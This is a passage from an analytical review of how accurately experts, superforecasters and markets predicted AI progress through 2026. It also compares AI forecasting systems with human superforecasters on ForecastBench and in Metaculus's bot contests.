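Traders had mixed results on the same benchmark. In July 2025, the play-money market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied a 57% chance of that score by the end of 2026, which was much closer to what happened than the LEAP experts' forecasts. But in May 2026, prices in *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027* implied only a 20% to 23% chance of a score that AI passed within about four months. Most of those trades were for less than $10.

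### Checking the other misses

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the programming question, already equal to the experts' median forecast for 2030. The result is imprecise because the test set was small. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. When FRI asked the question, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three.

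The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two of the 15 problems, and the actual score was five. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, or eight problems. The experts' forecast was too low by either figure, but a score of five out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points as a measure of a model's general ability. The question also resolves to the best score on any version of the test, which favours a model that happens to get problems that suit it.

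Todd writes that most people expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute dates METR's measurement to 8 May. The result was above the public's median forecast but still slightly below those of experts and superforecasters, with more than seven months left in 2026. Some panellists may have seen the news before answering, since the survey stayed open until 11 May.

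The experts' two forecasts for this measure imply very different growth rates. Their forecast of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours in April, implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months. But their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, which implies a doubling about every three years after 2026. They may have expected a sharp slowdown. One question also asked for a quantity and the other for a date, and this difference in wording may have affected their answers, as it had affected AI researchers' answers in earlier surveys.

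The error on AI-assisted work may come mostly from the starting figure. FRI had shown panellists an estimate of 2%, based on an early version of a study, so those who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 expected the share to double. A later version of the study gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% figure is comparable with that midpoint, the share grew by only about 40%, and the panel underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth.

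The revenue figures support Todd's view that superforecasters were among the most cautious, but some of FRI's other data do not. The superforecasters' median for METR's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts', and their median date for the eight-hour horizon was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. Todd's own forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too cautious, but his forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

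### Mathematics, the largest miss

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, when mathematicians had solved one of them, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public how likely AI was to solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The groups largely agreed, and the median expert gave a probability of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

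AI researchers had been even more cautious. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd.

In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news'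 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library also endorsed it.

The researchers' median of 2054 was 28 years too late. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, that median would imply about a 5% chance by November 2026, as would LEAP's forecast of 10% by the end of 2027. Some events with a 5% chance do happen, so this miss alone could have been bad luck. But AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October, so forecasters had misjudged its general ability in mathematics.

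LEAP's panellists had explained why they disagreed. Those with high forecasts saw medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and rising FrontierMath scores as signs that progress would continue. They also often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. A different company solved Navier–Stokes 20 months after he said this.

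Forecasters who gave low probabilities replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Several thought existing kinds of AI could not produce the new ideas needed to solve a Millennium problem. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he too expected a larger gap between answering hard questions and finding new ideas. The results of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against these arguments.

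### An official answer that may come years later

Another argument for low forecasts came from the resolution rules, and it still holds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, explains that the question resolves only when the Clay Institute recognises a solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. For a yes by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025.

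Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The experts' median of 10% for 2027 suggests that many had not applied the two-year rule. Others may have lowered their 2030 forecasts because of it, so the median of 20% for that year mixes views about mathematics with views about the institute's procedures. The forecast of 60% by 2040 is easier to interpret because a delay of a few years matters less over that period.

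The rules will also distort the scores. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve to no, and a forecast of 10% will count as too high even though AI solved the problems a year before the deadline. For 2030, the result depends partly on when the waiting period starts. Alpöge released computer code and no conventional paper. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. These are the Brier scores for 2030:

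| Forecast for 2030 | If the institute recognises a solution in time | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (median expert) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |

LEAP also requires five specialists to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) allows less human involvement, because the AI must operate independently, and it also requires a peer-reviewed publication. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count under the Metaculus question because Alpöge guided Claude's search.

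### Why early answers make forecasters look too cautious

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines over-represents events that happen early, as it did with Metaculus's open-ended date questions. Suppose a calibrated crowd gives each of 100 events a median date of 2035. About 50 should happen by then. If five have happened by the end of 2026, all five came before the median, and it is too soon for any of the other 95 to have missed it. Someone who scores only the five will wrongly conclude that the crowd always underestimates progress.

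Forecasts of record scores have the same bias. AI has already exceeded the experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2030, but if another benchmark improves slowly, nobody can show before 2030 that the forecast for it was too high. The bias also affects the Millennium forecasts, which people are discussing now only because AI succeeded early.

The bias cannot explain every miss, because AI Digest's questions all had the same deadline and Epoch reviewed them all. Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If each result were equally likely to be above or below the median, four or more would be above it 19% of the time. This is weak evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI, although the misses on Cybench and revenue were large.

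LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 are also nearly free of the bias, since less than a month remains and a record score cannot fall. The choice of questions matters more here, because Todd discusses only a handful of the roughly 40 questions the panel had answered by its eighth survey. Scores for every question that has reached its deadline would be better evidence of how much the panel underestimated AI.

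Some cautious forecasts have held up. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. They deserve only modest credit, because anyone who assumed that little would change would have forecast the same. But their accuracy shows that raising every AI forecast would have been a mistake. For example, anyone who expected a 94% score on FrontierMath to bring mass unemployment in the same year would have been badly wrong.

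In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records on AI earned them by taking capability trends seriously, and that they have done worse on politics, economics and culture. Nardo's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly came true while its political ones mostly did not. LEAP's panel had almost the opposite record, as it made large errors on capabilities but forecast the slow effect on the economy well. Both records are consistent with capabilities improving faster than they change the rest of society, although the growth in AI companies' revenue is an important exception.

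### A scenario that ran ahead of events

Kokotajlo later worked with Eli Lifland and others on *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates how fast each measure progressed relative to the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, so its valuation grew at around a third of the predicted pace.

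Across all the measures, they estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to roughly 75% in July 2026. The estimate depends on the averaging method, since the mean of the individual predictions, without first grouping them by category, was already 75% in February. In the scenario, the best model scored 85% on SWE-bench by mid-2025, while the actual best score was 74.5%. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then.

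On the same measure, progress on FrontierMath was more than four times as fast as LEAP's median expert had expected, since by September 2026 AI systems had reached a score forecast for the end of 2030. This compares one of LEAP's worst forecasts with an average of many of the scenario's forecasts, so it exaggerates the difference. The scenario was also meant to describe a likely course of events, and its authors' median dates were later. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier.

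## AI systems as forecasters of AI

People made nearly all the forecasts described so far. By mid-2026, AI systems could answer many forecasting questions about as accurately as strong human forecasters.

An AI forecasting system is usually a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a "scaffold". *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a scaffold as a program that leads the model through a long research process. One leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

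de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains why he stopped doubting such systems, though he now works with Preseen, a company that builds them. He had thought forecasting depended on human judgement, but he came to see much of that judgement as a substitute for analysis that people don't have time to do. An AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. To answer one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

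### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that uses only questions about the future, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute releases new questions every two weeks. By late 2025, each set had 250 questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. A program used databases to generate another 250, such as whether riots in the Philippines would become more frequent. All the questions are yes-or-no, and the two halves count equally.

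Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions in July 2024. The superforecasters' median was clearly more accurate than the best AI model (p < 0.001), while the best models roughly matched the public's median. By October 2025, many models had passed the public. The best of them, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with the superforecasters' 0.081, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

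GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had not answered any of the same questions, so FRI adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it measures difficulty by how inaccurate the market's forecasts were. On database questions, it uses AI models that answered questions in more than one round. Suppose an older model scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions, where the superforecasters scored 0.11. If the older model scores 0.17 on the 2026 questions and a new model scores 0.13, the new model and the superforecasters have both beaten the older model by 0.04, so they rank equally.

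This comparison assumes that the older model is as good at forecasting in 2026 as it was in 2024. If its knowledge has gone out of date, the comparison will overstate how hard the 2026 questions are and how good the new model is.

### Likely parity in July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would put it at least this far behind 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Those results are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with the systems being somewhat less accurate.

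AI had already matched the superforecasters on database questions in May. These questions suit AI because many can be answered by looking up data and calculating base rates. Market questions more often concern unusual events. Good Judgment reported that earlier in 2026, the closest AI system's error on market questions was still almost 50% higher than the superforecasters'. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions too.

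### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of contests for automated forecasting systems, which it calls bots. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions. Metaculus also chose ten professional forecasters, based on their track records on the site, to answer 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

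Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals had not answered, so a bot could not join the team by being lucky on the shared ones. It then combined each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions, and compared the probabilities that the two teams had given to the actual outcome:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A negative score means that the professionals did better.

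| Contest | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave the outcome a 41% chance when the professionals gave it 50%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to the bots giving it 49.9%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference, so it was not statistically significant, though this does not prove the teams were equally good. In spring, when the result was almost as close, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

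Four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

Part of the bots' improvement came from better scaffolds. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that gave OpenAI's o3 model a single standard prompt ranked second out of 96. By spring 2026, the best bot of this kind ranked 18th out of 173.

### Why ten bots did better than 274

In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the ten best scored −0.26. The pattern was similar in the spring contest, where the top bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse.

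Taking the median of the bots' forecasts explains much of this. Suppose the ten best bots give 80% to an event that happens, and the other 264 give it 70%. The median of all 274 is 70%, so the ten best have no effect on it. The full team scores 100 × ln(0.80/0.70), or about 13 points, less than the ten best alone.

Adding bots can still help if they are good and make different mistakes, but it does not reduce an error that all the bots share. Many bots depend on the same few models. The ten best outside developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 misinterprets a rule or lacks a fact, several bots are likely to make the same mistake.

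Bots can also share instructions. Metaculus entered 65 bots of its own with the same prompt, which told them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible for a contest in which 67% of yes-or-no questions resolved to no. On a question about a fast-rising AI benchmark, it could push all 65 bots towards forecasts that are too low.

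In the summer result, the added bots were also less accurate, so the effect of shared errors cannot be separated from the effect of weaker members. The spring result is more informative about shared errors. Going from two strong bots to ten barely helped, as expected if their errors were similar, though the differences were small enough to be noise.

The practical lesson for building a team is to select accurate members first and then look for differences among them. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in spring, included xAI's Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of the other models. Metaculus suggests testing teams of strong bots that complement one another. The result also fits evidence from the IARPA tournament, where the choice of forecasters mattered more than the formula for combining their forecasts.

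### When forecasters expected AI to overtake them

In LEAP's fifth survey, which FRI published in February 2026, respondents forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had extended a straight line through past scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

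FRI found likely parity four months before the trend line's date, but this did not settle the LEAP question, which requires an AI system to score better than the superforecasters' median. Parity means that the data cannot show which side is more accurate, so a system can reach it with a slightly worse score. The forecast of 2028 could therefore still be about right.

A better score would not necessarily mean greater skill. A LEAP respondent quoted by Good Judgment pointed out that if FRI tests enough systems, one will eventually beat the baseline by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%. It would be lower if the systems made similar errors. Some superforecasters gave early dates partly because they thought the benchmark's design favoured AI, so their forecasts did not simply reflect a high opinion of AI's judgement.

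### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the claim of parity between AI systems and superforecasters. In *Not So Fast* (2026), it objects that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compares improving AI systems with people who last took part in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. FRI itself warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

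Human forecasters have one advantage in comparisons with AI systems, because their score comes from the median forecast of many people. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it unfair to compare this median with a single model's forecast. The objection applies less to systems like Cassi's, which already combine several models.

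Good Judgment also argues that some market questions are really database questions. Its examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. If many are like these, Cassi's lead on market questions is weaker evidence of judgement about unusual events.

Another problem is that a system can score well by copying market forecasts, without adding any information. For its main leaderboard, FRI gave models the current market forecasts, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted the exact market figure. Good Judgment says nobody has checked whether the newer systems also copy.

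It also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92% has a Brier score of only 0.006, where 0 is perfect, so this one meeting is little evidence that they were better than the market.

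FRI planned a new round for autumn 2026 with superforecasters, new database questions, and questions answered with numerical quantiles. This would allow a direct comparison on the same questions. Good Judgment expects the round to bring the comparison up to date only temporarily, and would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the topics.

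### AI questions, long horizons and conditional forecasts

No one has yet measured well how accurately AI systems forecast AI developments. Metaculus's spring contest included questions about AI companies, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, but neither its report nor FRI's July report gives separate scores for AI questions.

The evidence is mostly anecdotal and discouraging. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and it did so in September. He adds that some experts see no special problem with forecasting AI. But even AI systems that match superforecasters may forecast AI progress poorly, since Todd found that superforecasters were among the groups that most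 underestimated recent progress. AI systems that read human forecasts and market prices could also inherit the same errors.

No results exist for AI systems' forecasts of events decades ahead. ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead on some database questions, but the first three-year forecasts will not come due until July 2027, and the first ten-year forecasts not until 2034. Under the original rules, FRI scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast. A system could therefore earn a good score on a distant question by agreeing with the crowd, even if the crowd was wrong.

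FRI's work on cruxes used conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The original ForecastBench tested a related skill by asking models for the probability that two events would both happen. If the chance of the first event is 20% and the chance of both is 6%, the chance of the second given the first is 6/20, or 30%. FRI did not put these combined questions to people, so there is no human score for comparison.

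According to Alexander, FRI later tested conditional forecasts directly and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. He dates the test to about a year before his November 2026 article, so the result may understate what current systems can do. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and expected better evidence from a new benchmark within months.

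Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. For example, a forecast might correctly link mask mandates to high infection rates, but only because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is already bad. To study this problem, FRI is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting could be similar in the game and in the real world, but nobody has tested this.
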